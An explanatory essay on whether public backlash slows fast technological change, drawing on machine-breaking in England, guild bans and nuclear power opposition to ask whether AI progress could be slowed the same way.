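# Public backlash as a brake on fast technological change, and whether it could slow AI

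## What a backlash is and how it can slow a technology

People who expect to lose from a new technology, or who fear it, have often organized against it. Workers have broken machines, residents have fought building permits, and voters have backed politicians who promised bans. Such reactions could make rapid technological progress partly limit itself, because a larger upheaval would bring a stronger reaction. But the reaction may also fail, or come after the technology has spread. Opposition helped stop the building of nuclear power plants in several countries, while ride-hailing companies kept growing despite many of the rules that taxi drivers and cities tried to hold them to.

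Here, a backlash is organized political, legal, labor or consumer resistance provoked by a technology's spread or effects. Political scientists often use the word more narrowly. In *Backlash*, Johanna Speyer notes that scholars still dispute the definition, and cites Karen Alter and Michael Zürn, who define a backlash as resistance that aims to restore an earlier state of affairs, has extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream public debate. A town council's vote against a data center at an ordinary zoning meeting wouldn't meet that definition, because a zoning vote isn't extraordinary, but it would still stop the data center from being built. The broader definition is therefore more useful for asking whether a backlash can slow a technology.

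Defining a backlash as "organized" excludes many cases in which people avoid a technology. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, Bauer (1995) counted a refusal to buy something as resistance only when it was deliberate, as in a boycott. He conceded that silent, everyday avoidance can hinder a technology just as effectively. If customers stay away because a product is dull or expensive, demand is weak but there is no backlash, though sales may look the same as under a boycott.

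### Endogenous brakes

An endogenous brake is a slowing force that a technology's own advance produces, and backlash is one example. A metal shortage is usually an outside limit, which would hold a technology back however people felt about it. Planned regulation also differs from backlash. Aviation authorities routinely inspect aircraft and license pilots, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, such strict safety control meets no significant political opposition. These rules may slow aviation a little, but without public outcry. However, a routine permit may go unnoticed for decades until a project's opponents find that they can contest it, so the distinction between regulation and backlash can be unclear in practice.

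The closest statement of this idea for AI comes from Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. In *Homeostatic AI Progress* (April 2025), he argued that very fast progress would slow itself down. He described three frictions that grow with speed: AI companies strain as they turn from research groups into giant businesses, customers' demand for existing models leaves less compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems) for developing new ones, and the public gets angry. Only the third is backlash, but the compute shortage is also an endogenous brake, because in his account the technology's success makes it worse. If AI progress slowed, observers would have to work out which of these frictions had caused it.

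Leicht expects speed to matter because institutions can absorb gradual change. He contrasts the automation of weaving, which came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, with the automation of farming, which went slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but earlier work describes the underlying political mechanism. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, started from the observation that groups who expect to lose from innovation try to use the political system to suppress it.

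### The feedback loop

The loop begins when a technology spreads. While it stays in laboratories or among enthusiasts, few outsiders have reason to care about it. Wider use brings it to people who never chose it, such as workers whose employers install it or households next to a building site.

Next, harm becomes visible or people come to fear it. An event such as an accident or a scandal often turns existing unease into action. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. They single out four that ended within the year they began, including the fight over an algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular institution's decision, and that institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.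 Campaigns against harms that had not yet happened did worse. Google employees failed to end a contract with the Israeli government, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development did not get one. Pi and colleagues chose their cases for variety and relied on public records, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, but the contrast is a reasonable guide to what makes a quick win possible.

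Fear can still prompt political action early. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examines the politics of AI and work across 33 parliaments, governments can step in before stable groups of winners and losers have formed. They may use that opening to restrict a technology, or to speed it up by subsidizing adoption and building infrastructure.

Many grievances stall at the third step, organization, because everyone who dislikes a technology gains if someone else does the work of fighting it. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, wrote that the groups that tend to overcome this problem have a valuable skill or machine at stake, live close together, and work in old trades with established associations and some practice in collective action. The benefits of a new technology usually go to consumers, who are numerous and scattered, and Mokyr thought this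 gave its opponents an advantage. A grievance also needs a political opening and a persuasive account of what has gone wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls these political opportunity and framing, and lists both among the processes that lead to collective action.

An organized group then needs a control point, a step it can block in making or using the technology. Building permits, market approvals and operating licenses are control points. Mokyr's central principle is that resistance almost always works outside the market, through law, licensing, strikes or violence. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. The city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his craft, then threatened to jail anyone who did.

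Some technologies offer far more of these openings than others. By Bauer's count, nuclear power operated at 423 sites in 24 countries in 1990, and each site required something close to a yes-or-no decision. Computers spread through millions of small purchases, so a movement had no single decision to oppose. Bauer judged resistance strongest against nuclear power and weakest against information technology. He thought the likely reasons included this difference in the choices people faced and the scale of a possible disaster. He wrote in 1995, before computing depended on vast data centers that need permits.

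Opponents seldom hold the control point themselves, so the outcome depends heavily on the officials who do. Different levels of government may disagree. Mokyr found that special interests in eighteenth-century Russia and Spain worked through local authorities to undo the modernizing policies of central governments. Higher governments also sometimes override restrictions that lower ones have set, which is called preemption.

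If the opponents succeed, they obtain a binding restriction, meaning a law, ruling, permit refusal or buyers' refusal that stops the technology's makers from doing something they otherwise would have done. Growth may then slow by more than the restriction alone would cause. According to Mokyr, heavy resistance also discourages inventors from coming up with new ideas. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* describes a similar effect among users, whose distrust slows adoption and adds to the demand for regulation.

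The loop can also end with a repaired technology that grows as fast as before. Bauer compared resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is going wrong, draws attention to it and prompts a change in behavior. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators forced manufacturers to clean up the exhaust, and people kept driving. Institutions under attack also fight back by denying the harm, keeping evidence secret or delaying reforms they have agreed to. Idaho residents challenged the state's formula for budgeting disability care under Medicaid, a public health insurance program, and won a court-mandated replacement in 2017. Pi and colleagues report that the state had still not fully carried it out in 2026.

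### Four stages, and three things to slow

Four events mark the course of a backlash:

1. the first organized opposition;
2. the first binding restriction;
3. a measurable slowing of the technology;
4. a reversal, if one comes, in which opponents lose the restriction or the technology resumes its growth.

The latency of each of these stages is the time it takes to reach that stage after the technology's first commercial use. The first two stages are fairly easy to find because protests and rulings leave dated records. Slowing is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with the earlier trend or with places that had no such restriction. Even then, a local decline may be displacement, meaning that the activity moved to a place or form the restriction doesn't cover. A moratorium, which is a temporary halt to approvals or construction, can look dramatic but have no visible effect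 on the totals a few years later.

Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began roughly 20 years after the first innovation for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after for information technology and 8 to 10 years after for biotechnology. He took the shrinking gap between policy attention and media attention as a sign that the public was becoming more sensitive to technological issues. The pattern is suggestive, but it covers only three technologies and its press data come from Germany and Italy. The starting dates are also debatable, since his own table of commercial milestones for information technology runs from 1954 to IBM's personal computer in 1981. And the estimates measure the time to controversy, not to a binding restriction.

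A backlash may slow the growth of what a technology can do, the building of its infrastructure, or its use. It can slow one of these without slowing the others, as happened with printing. Scribes' guilds resisted the use of the press in the 1460s and soon lost, since the benefits were vast and scribes could find other work as clerks. The printers then formed guilds of their own, which by Mokyr's account kept printing technology from improving for some three centuries, until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

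How closely the three are linked in AI is disputed. Leicht's argument needs a firm link between use and capability: companies must sell AI widely to justify the enormous investments that further progress requires, so a public that blocks sales also slows research. He writes that the link could break if AI speeds up AI research directly or helps relieve the chip shortage, or if developers keep their best systems to themselves and continue their research. In 2025 he thought all of these unlikely, but granted that readers who expect AI to accelerate its own development might not find his model persuasive. Policy can also separate the three deliberately. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, favors letting people keep running existing systems while restraining the development of new ones, because that would make restraint cheaper and easier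 to defend politically.

### How much growth comes before the brake

A backlash that works may still work too late. Suppose that some quantity doubles every *d* months and that the brake takes *L* months to bite. After *t* months the quantity has grown 2^(t/d)-fold, so before the brake has any effect it grows

2^(L/d)-fold.

If a brake takes two years to work (L = 24 months), a quantity that doubles every eight months will double three times in that period, growing 8-fold. One that doubles every two months will double twelve times, growing 4,096-fold. Opponents of the faster technology would have to act within six months to hold it to 8-fold growth.

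These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual technology. The formula assumes that restrictions take full effect at once, but most tighten gradually. It also requires something countable, such as users or compute, and there is no agreed unit for what an AI system can do.

The argument that fast progress limits itself is weakest on timing. Leicht claims that faster progress meets more friction, which concerns the strength of the brake. How much growth happens before the brake takes effect depends on the ratio of L, the delay before it does, to d, the doubling time. If L shrank in proportion to d, speed would make no difference to that growth. Part of L probably does shrink, because a faster technology does visible harm sooner, but elections and court calendars don't speed up with it. Suppose the original 24-month delay consists of twelve months before people notice the harm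 and twelve more before institutions act. If the doubling time falls from eight months to two, and the first wait falls in proportion to three months while the second stays at twelve, L is now 15 months. The quantity then grows about 181-fold before the brake takes effect, compared with 8-fold at the original speed and 4,096-fold if L had stayed at 24 months. A capability surge, in which AI abilities that would normally take years to develop arrive within months, would put this kind of strain on every institution that might respond.

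### The Collingridge dilemma

Opponents of a technology can't easily make up for delay by starting sooner. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". People who study technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

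Vested interests are only one reason an established technology is hard to control, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw several others from his work. Other systems grow up around a technology and come to depend on it. Competing firms or countries stop exploring alternatives and race to improve the version they have. Experts with a stake in it deflect criticism. Mistakes in large projects with long lead times and specialized infrastructure are expensive to undo. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build enough plants to meet it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears to have been right. He advised favoring technologies whose errors people can find quickly and fix cheaply, often many small units rather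 than a few huge ones, and keeping other options open. Genus and Stirling fault him for not saying how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain influence over those with more power.

*The Closing Window* describes the same trap for AI. As the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, restraining it would cause more immediate disruption, and investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. But job losses or misuse could erode public support during the same years. The dilemma alone can't tell us whether reliance on AI or opposition to it will grow faster, so we would need evidence to find out.

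The dilemma is not absolute, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of experience and finds that regulators often did catch up, especially where a new technology did harm in a familiar way, through known pollutants or energy use. Scientists and funders have even acted before the evidence was in. Researchers halted early work on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, while they assessed the danger. Control was harder where the harm came through a newly discovered mechanism, where it depended on how people chose to behave, or where one name covered a loose bundle of capabilities. The article puts artificial intelligence in that last group. But a data center is a large building that draws a measurable amount of electricity, and its neighbors can object to it without knowing what the models inside will be able to do.

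## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The first Luddites earned their living on machines, though people now use the word for anyone who dislikes new technology. They were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on knitting frames, the same kind of machine they broke. The University of Nottingham traces their distress to overproduction, to the Napoleonic War, which hindered exports, and to a new fashion for trousers instead of breeches and hose. Mokyr likewise thinks aversion to new machinery explains only part of the movement.

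### The Luddites

The dispute began with a broken agreement about wages. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* dates the first recorded incidents to February 1811, when small groups of knitters slipped into workshops northwest of Nottingham and removed the jack wires from the frames, often hiding them in local churches. The hosiers who employed them made no concessions. After a mass meeting in Nottingham in March, the knitters began smashing machines. The attacks grew through the summer and peaked in late autumn, despite the presence of many troops. In 1812 machine-breaking spread to the West Riding of Yorkshire and to Lancashire, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

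The government was slow to react, but then sent an army. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives its size as about 13,000 soldiers. Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* gives 12,000, still more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsular War in 1808. Parliament also raised the penalty for machine-breaking, which had been a crime since 1721 and could already get offenders sent to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 made it punishable by death, according to History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. Lord Byron defended the knitters in his first speech in the House of Lords, but according to Arnold Local History Group's *The Luddites*, they received no legislative support.

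Judges sentenced seven frame-breakers to a combined 70 years of transportation in March 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The main wave of attacks had subsided by December 1812, so the York hangings can't have ended it. EBSCO attributes the decline to both vigorous suppression and an improving economy. The troops, the new law and the recovery all came within about a year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, when Luddites raided Heathcoat and Boden's mill in Loughborough. The Luddites reached only the first of the four stages of a backlash. They organized within weeks but never obtained a binding restriction.

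### The Swing riots

The next great wave of machine-breaking came from farm workers. In winter, laborers traditionally threshed grain by hand, swinging a flail to loosen it from the husk, and this work supplied up to half of their income for the season. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but the early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few until prices fell after 1810. Women and boys could run the machines, which made each worker about five times as productive when driven by horses and about ten times when driven by water.

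In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot. The unrest took its name from "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters to farmers. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Army units put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

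How long organized opposition took to form therefore depends on the starting date. The Swing riots began about 44 years after Meikle's invention and about 20 years after rapid adoption started, but they then spread to most of the country within months. A poor harvest, bad weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped to set them off. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said that somebody will always throw a match, so the thing to explain is why the forest was dry.

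### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians had long listed threshing machines among the causes of the Swing riots, alongside strained poor relief and the enclosure of common land, which had cost many laborers their grazing. Nobody had measured how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that had a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture and matched the combined data to records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

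Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one. The gap alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Some unrecorded feature of a parish might have encouraged both. Farmers who feared trouble may also have avoided buying machines, in which case the gap would understate the effect.

To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers grew more of it on light soils than on heavy clay. The share of clay in a parish thus affected how many machines its farmers bought, but laborers presumably had no reason to riot over clay itself. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with none, and fewer than half as many riots. Heavy-soil parishes didn't differ noticeably from the others in population density,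 occupations, spending on the poor or the amount of unrest before 1830. These checks make the causal claim fairly convincing, but they can't rule out a shock specific to 1830, such as a harvest failure that hurt wheat districts most.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6, which is too large if taken literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots, so at 6.4 riots per machine, the machines would account for about 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place.

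The most likely explanation is that the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes, about one in nine, had a published advertisement mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean roughly 0.7 per actual machine. This correction is crude, but it suggests the effect is closer to the simple estimate than to the headline one.

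Laborers rioted less over machines where they could find work elsewhere. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller samples.

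### What happened to the threshing machine

The army defeated the rioters, but Mokyr writes that they succeeded in slowing the machine's spread. He gives no figures. The machine records that Caprettini and Voth collected stop in July 1830, just before the riots, so they can't show how large the slowdown was or how long it lasted.

The revolt slowed the spread of threshing machines even though it was crushed and the law protected the machines, because soldiers could punish people who broke them but couldn't make farmers buy them. A farmer deciding whether to replace a broken thresher had to weigh the savings against the risk that someone would burn down the barn, and laborers who would thresh by hand were easy to find in winter. Threshing machines were also harder to guard than mill machinery because they stood on isolated farms across the country rather than together in one building. If farmers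 held back for these reasons, their reluctance was a kind of buyers' refusal that didn't require a vote in Parliament.

### Who resists, and who wins

In Mokyr's account, resisters need a valuable skill to protect, losses concentrated enough to organize around, and authorities who side with them or at least don't intervene. He argues that Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution was that its government consistently backed innovators against resisters, and the case of the Luddites fits this well.

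The Swing rioters fit it less well. Mokyr contrasts them with the handloom weavers, who rioted against the power loom in the 1820s but failed to slow it. He suggests that the weavers' losses were too widely spread for them to organize. But farm laborers were at least as scattered, and the government was just as hostile to them. The difference in outcome may have had more to do with how easily owners could protect their machines or do without them.

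Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that economic losers often decide whether a technology is adopted. They argue that groups without political power can't block it, and that groups with secure power have no need to because they can let it in and tax the profits. Under their political-loser hypothesis, the groups likely to block a technology are those that have power and expect the technology to take it away.

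Their model makes the argument exact. A ruler who also owns the old technology can pay a cost *C* to keep out a better one. Holding power is worth *T* in taxes on citizens. The old technology earns a profit *P*, and if a rival introduces the new one, a ruler still in office can collect *R* by taxing it. The ruler keeps power with probability *q* after blocking the technology and with a lower or equal probability *s* after allowing it. Blocking pays when

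(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*.

Suppose *T* is 10, *P* is 3, *R* is 5 and *C* is 1. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, *q* and *s* are both 1 and the left side is −2, so the ruler allows the technology. If allowing it cuts the ruler's chance of staying in power to one half, the left side rises to 5.5 and the ruler blocks it, even though the technology is no worse.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply this theory to nineteenth-century landowners, who all over Europe stood to lose money from industrialization. In Britain and Germany, landowners expected to keep their political power and did not resist. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, absolute monarchs and landed elites feared that industry would bring revolution, and they obstructed it. By 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometers of railway track, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia 501. Those figures are consistent with the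 theory but don't test it, because poorer countries would have built fewer railways anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson describe their explanation of why the countries differed as speculative.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution usually sided with workers against labor-replacing machines because they feared unrest. Frey and Rahbari note that several European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for this reason. Britain's government was the first to side with the inventors. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's argument, attributes the change to the rise of a commercial class that profited from machinery and had influence in Parliament.

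The three accounts disagree about whose fear or interest matters. For Mokyr, organized producers can win by lobbying even if no ruler feels threatened. For Acemoglu and Robinson, the elite blocks a technology to save itself, whether or not workers object. For Frey, rulers fear the workers, so people with no vote can still get a technology banned if they look dangerous enough. All three agree that the Luddites, who organized within months, lost because they had little political power and faced a state that backed the machines and had the troops to defend them. Unrest could still win other concessions. Parliament did not ban the threshing machine after the Swing riots, but it widened the franchise in 1832, and Caprettini and Voth point to research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed.

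### Bans that held

Some groups did keep machines out for generations, as the printers' guilds did with improved presses. The longest English case was that of the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woolen cloth. Workers in the finishing trade fiercely opposed it, and a law of 1551 prohibited it. According to Mokyr, the authorities enforced the ban until the last decades of the eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed it only in 1809, after heavy lobbying on both sides and two years before the first Luddite attacks.

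The gig mill fits the political-loser hypothesis poorly, since cloth finishers didn't rule England and one finishing machine hardly threatened those who did. It fits Mokyr and Frey better. But Acemoglu and Robinson were writing about major economic change, so both claims can be true. A trade may keep out a single machine for centuries, while it takes a ruler to keep out railways or factories. Emperor Francis I of Austria, for instance, blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. A ban that a frightened monarch imposes without any public campaign isn't a backlash, even if it slows technology more than most backlashes do.

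It is also hard to tell how much of Britain's openness came from its government, because weak opponents would have produced the same result as a friendly state. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2026) reports Mokyr saying that Britain's guilds were too weak to stop the new technologies. The wool trade offers a rough way to separate the two explanations, because every English region was under the same Parliament. Resistance was well organized in the western counties, where Mokyr writes that the industry lost out and declined. Organized resistance could still keep machines out of a district after the state had turned against it, but the local industry suffered as a result.

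France had a similar experience on a larger scale. In 1789 a crowd of artisans in Saint-Étienne destroyed the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had shown an interest in mass-producing flatware by machine, and armorers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to build muskets from interchangeable parts. Mokyr suggests that such events may be why interchangeable parts became known as the American System, despite their French origins. The sewing machine also met resistance in France but flourished in the United States, so resistance displaced these technologies without stopping them.

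Foreign competition could also change a ruler's mind. Russia's tsars stopped opposing industry after losing the Crimean War, which had shown how vulnerable their backward technology made them. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a later model in which an outside threat makes an elite less willing to block a technology, even one that endangers its hold on power.

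## Nuclear power, 1954 to the present

Opponents had far more ways to block reactors than threshing machines, because nobody could build or run a reactor without a government's permission. Congress ended the federal monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954, and the first commercial American plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The first organized opposition had begun in 1956, when a group of unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the construction permit for a reactor near Detroit. The unions won in a federal appeals court but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

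### The United States, 1956 to 1979

Over the next few years, opponents fought reactors at particular sites. Pacific Gas and Electric planned one at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, close to the San Andreas Fault. Local residents organized against it, and government geologists questioned whether the site was safe from earthquakes. The company withdrew in 1964, after the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, judged the site unsuitable. The withdrawal came seven years after Shippingport opened and stopped only one plant.

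The first restriction on the whole industry came in July 1971, 14 years after Shippingport, when a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC itself had to examine the environmental effects of every plant. The AEC had told its hearing boards to consider effects other than radiation only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had argued that the agency was ignoring the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC issued only four construction permits in 1971, while it rewrote its rules, but 23 in 1974. Calvert Cliffs opened in 1975.

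Utilities kept ordering reactors despite the ruling, and orders peaked two years later. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 reactors ordered in the United States between 1953 and 2003.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
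| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |
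| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 87 |

Orders for new reactors collapsed in 1975, about 18 years after the Shippingport plant opened. The best-known events of the American backlash came later. In June 1976 California's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. In the spring of 1977 some 2,000 members and supporters of the Clamshell Alliance occupied the construction site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414 of them. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Regulators issued no full-power operating licenses that year, and they issued no construction permits from 1980 through the end of the century.

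The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't have caused the fall in orders, which happened four years earlier. Utilities had also cancelled 53 reactors before 1979, out of an eventual 124. None of the 41 reactors they ordered after 1973 went into service.

Nuclear power kept growing long after the orders stopped, because utilities were still finishing plants from the boom. The number of operable reactors peaked at 112 in 1990. It then fell to 104, but those reactors ran more of the time, so they generated about a third more electricity in 2003 than the larger fleet had in 1990. Electricity output alone therefore showed no sign of a brake for decades.

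### Where opponents could block a plant

**Licensing hearings.** A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating license to run it. Opponents could take part in the public hearings on both, call their own experts and question the company's. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, they brought out doubts among the government's researchers. Congress then split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work in 1975. Opponents mostly won delays, and outright refusals were very rare. A licensing board first denied an operating license in 1984, for the Byron plant in Illinois, which received one later that year.

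After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required evacuation plans, which gave local governments a way to obstruct a plant that was already standing. Suffolk County, on Long Island, refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham reactor. Shoreham got its full-power license in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

**Environmental review.** After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, opponents could sue over an inadequate environmental study as well as an unsafe design. The Supreme Court limited these challenges in 1978, when it ruled that judges couldn't impose hearing procedures beyond those Congress had required.

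**State law.** Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, so courts could have struck down a state ban based on safety. California's legislators instead justified their restriction on new plants on economic grounds, because a utility with nowhere to send its spent fuel might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 1983. Legislators had passed the law as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected days later by about two to one, so the antinuclear movement got a restriction despite losing the vote. Several other states adopted similar conditions.

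In rate cases, state commissions decided what a utility could charge its customers, and therefore who paid for an unfinished or overpriced plant. This made reactors an issue for people who cared about their electric bills but had no opinion about radiation. New Hampshire's governor lost his seat in 1978 after he defended charging customers for the Seabrook plant while it was under construction, and the legislature banned the practice the next year. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Mass arrests of protesters at Seabrook had drawn far more attention, but the ban on early charges probably did the company more harm. One of the plant's two planned reactors opened in 1990.

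### How delay became cost

Reactors are expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so a utility had to borrow heavily years before it had any electricity to sell. A plant's overnight cost leaves out interest, as if workers could build it in one night. The actual cost includes interest, so it rises the longer construction takes.

Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $1 billion. The utility spends $200 million at the start of each of five years and borrows all of it at 10 percent. By the end of the fifth year it owes about $1.34 billion. If opponents then hold up the operating license for *N* years, the debt grows to

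$1.34 billion × 1.1^*N*.

Interest over a five-year wait after construction raises the utility's debt to $2.16 billion. Spreading the same construction spending evenly over ten years would have brought the debt to only $1.75 billion, because the utility would have borrowed much of the money later. A delay before construction starts costs little in interest. Delay is most expensive when the plant is finished and idle, which is when opponents of Shoreham and Seabrook were fighting over evacuation plans.

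The damage also depends on the interest rate. The five-year wait would add about $0.32 billion to the debt at 5 percent, compared with $0.82 billion at 10 percent. Yields on utility bonds roughly doubled between the early 1970s and 1981, so the same lawsuit became much more costly even if the movement behind it had not changed. Part of that increase compensated lenders for inflation, so the real burden was smaller than the nominal figures above. The example also leaves out what a delayed utility had to pay for staff and for electricity bought elsewhere.

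This makes it hard to divide the blame between protesters and bankers, because both contribute to the cost of a delay. It also explains how opponents could ruin projects even though they almost never got one refused.

### Similar movements, different results

Western Europe had movements like the American one, and some won more. In February 1975, work began on a reactor at Wyhl, in the wine-growing country of southwestern West Germany, and residents occupied the site the next day. Police removed them, but within the week a crowd of about 28,000 retook the site, and protesters stayed for months. A court suspended construction that March. The legal fight went on until the 1980s, when the state government abandoned the plant, even though a higher court had by then ruled in favor of building it.

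In November 1978, Austria's government held a referendum on opening the new nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, which was ready to run, and 50.5 percent voted against it. Parliament then banned nuclear power generation. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted no to get rid of him. Their votes may have decided the result, since the margin was about 30,000. Zwentendorf never opened, and Austrian utilities built a coal plant nearby.

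Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He argued that the movements had similar grievances but faced different political systems. It mattered how easily newcomers could influence policy through parties, legislatures and interest groups, and how well the state could carry out a policy it had chosen. The state's ability to do so depended on how centralized it was, how much control it had over industry and how independent its courts were.

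| Country | Access for newcomers | State's ability to carry out policy | Typical tactics | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | Lawsuits, hearings, ballot measures | Long delays, cancellations, no new orders |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Party politics, referendum | Promised phase-out |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations, mass protests, lawsuits | Long delays, few new plants |
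| France | Closed | Strong | Mass protests | Construction largely as planned |

The French government announced a huge reactor program in 1974 without a parliamentary vote, and a single state-owned utility built it. Tens of thousands of people marched on the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977. A police grenade killed one of them, and construction continued. Opponents won at Plogoff, in Brittany, where François Mitterrand canceled a planned plant after becoming president in 1981, but they had few ways to delay the rest of the program.

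Sweden seemed to have gone furthest toward accepting opponents' demands, but its promised phase-out restricted nuclear power less than West Germany's stalemate did. A Swedish government able to carry out a phase-out was also able to postpone it. The Center Party took up the opponents' cause and led the government from 1976. In a 1980 referendum, all three options included an eventual end to nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. But the winning option also let utilities finish the plants they had begun, and the number of reactors rose from six to twelve by 1985. Only two of them closed because of the phase-out, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements.

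Kitschelt's explanation fits the four countries well, but this is a weak test because each country is the only example of its type. The match between tactics and political systems is also loose. The Seabrook occupation was modeled on Wyhl, though Americans had plenty of access to courts and legislatures. Kolb gives a more believable, though less tidy, account in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which extends the comparison to 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goal was. Which political opportunities helped a movement also depended on what it wanted.

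### Would nuclear power have stalled anyway?

American utilities had good reasons, unrelated to protest, to stop ordering reactors. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, but growth fell to roughly half that after the oil shock of 1973. A utility planning ten years ahead needs to nearly double its supply if demand grows at 7 percent, but needs only about 40 percent more at 3.5 percent. Many of the reactors on order in 1974 would therefore not be needed on schedule. Utilities also canceled coal plants in these years, although coal faced no comparable opposition movement.

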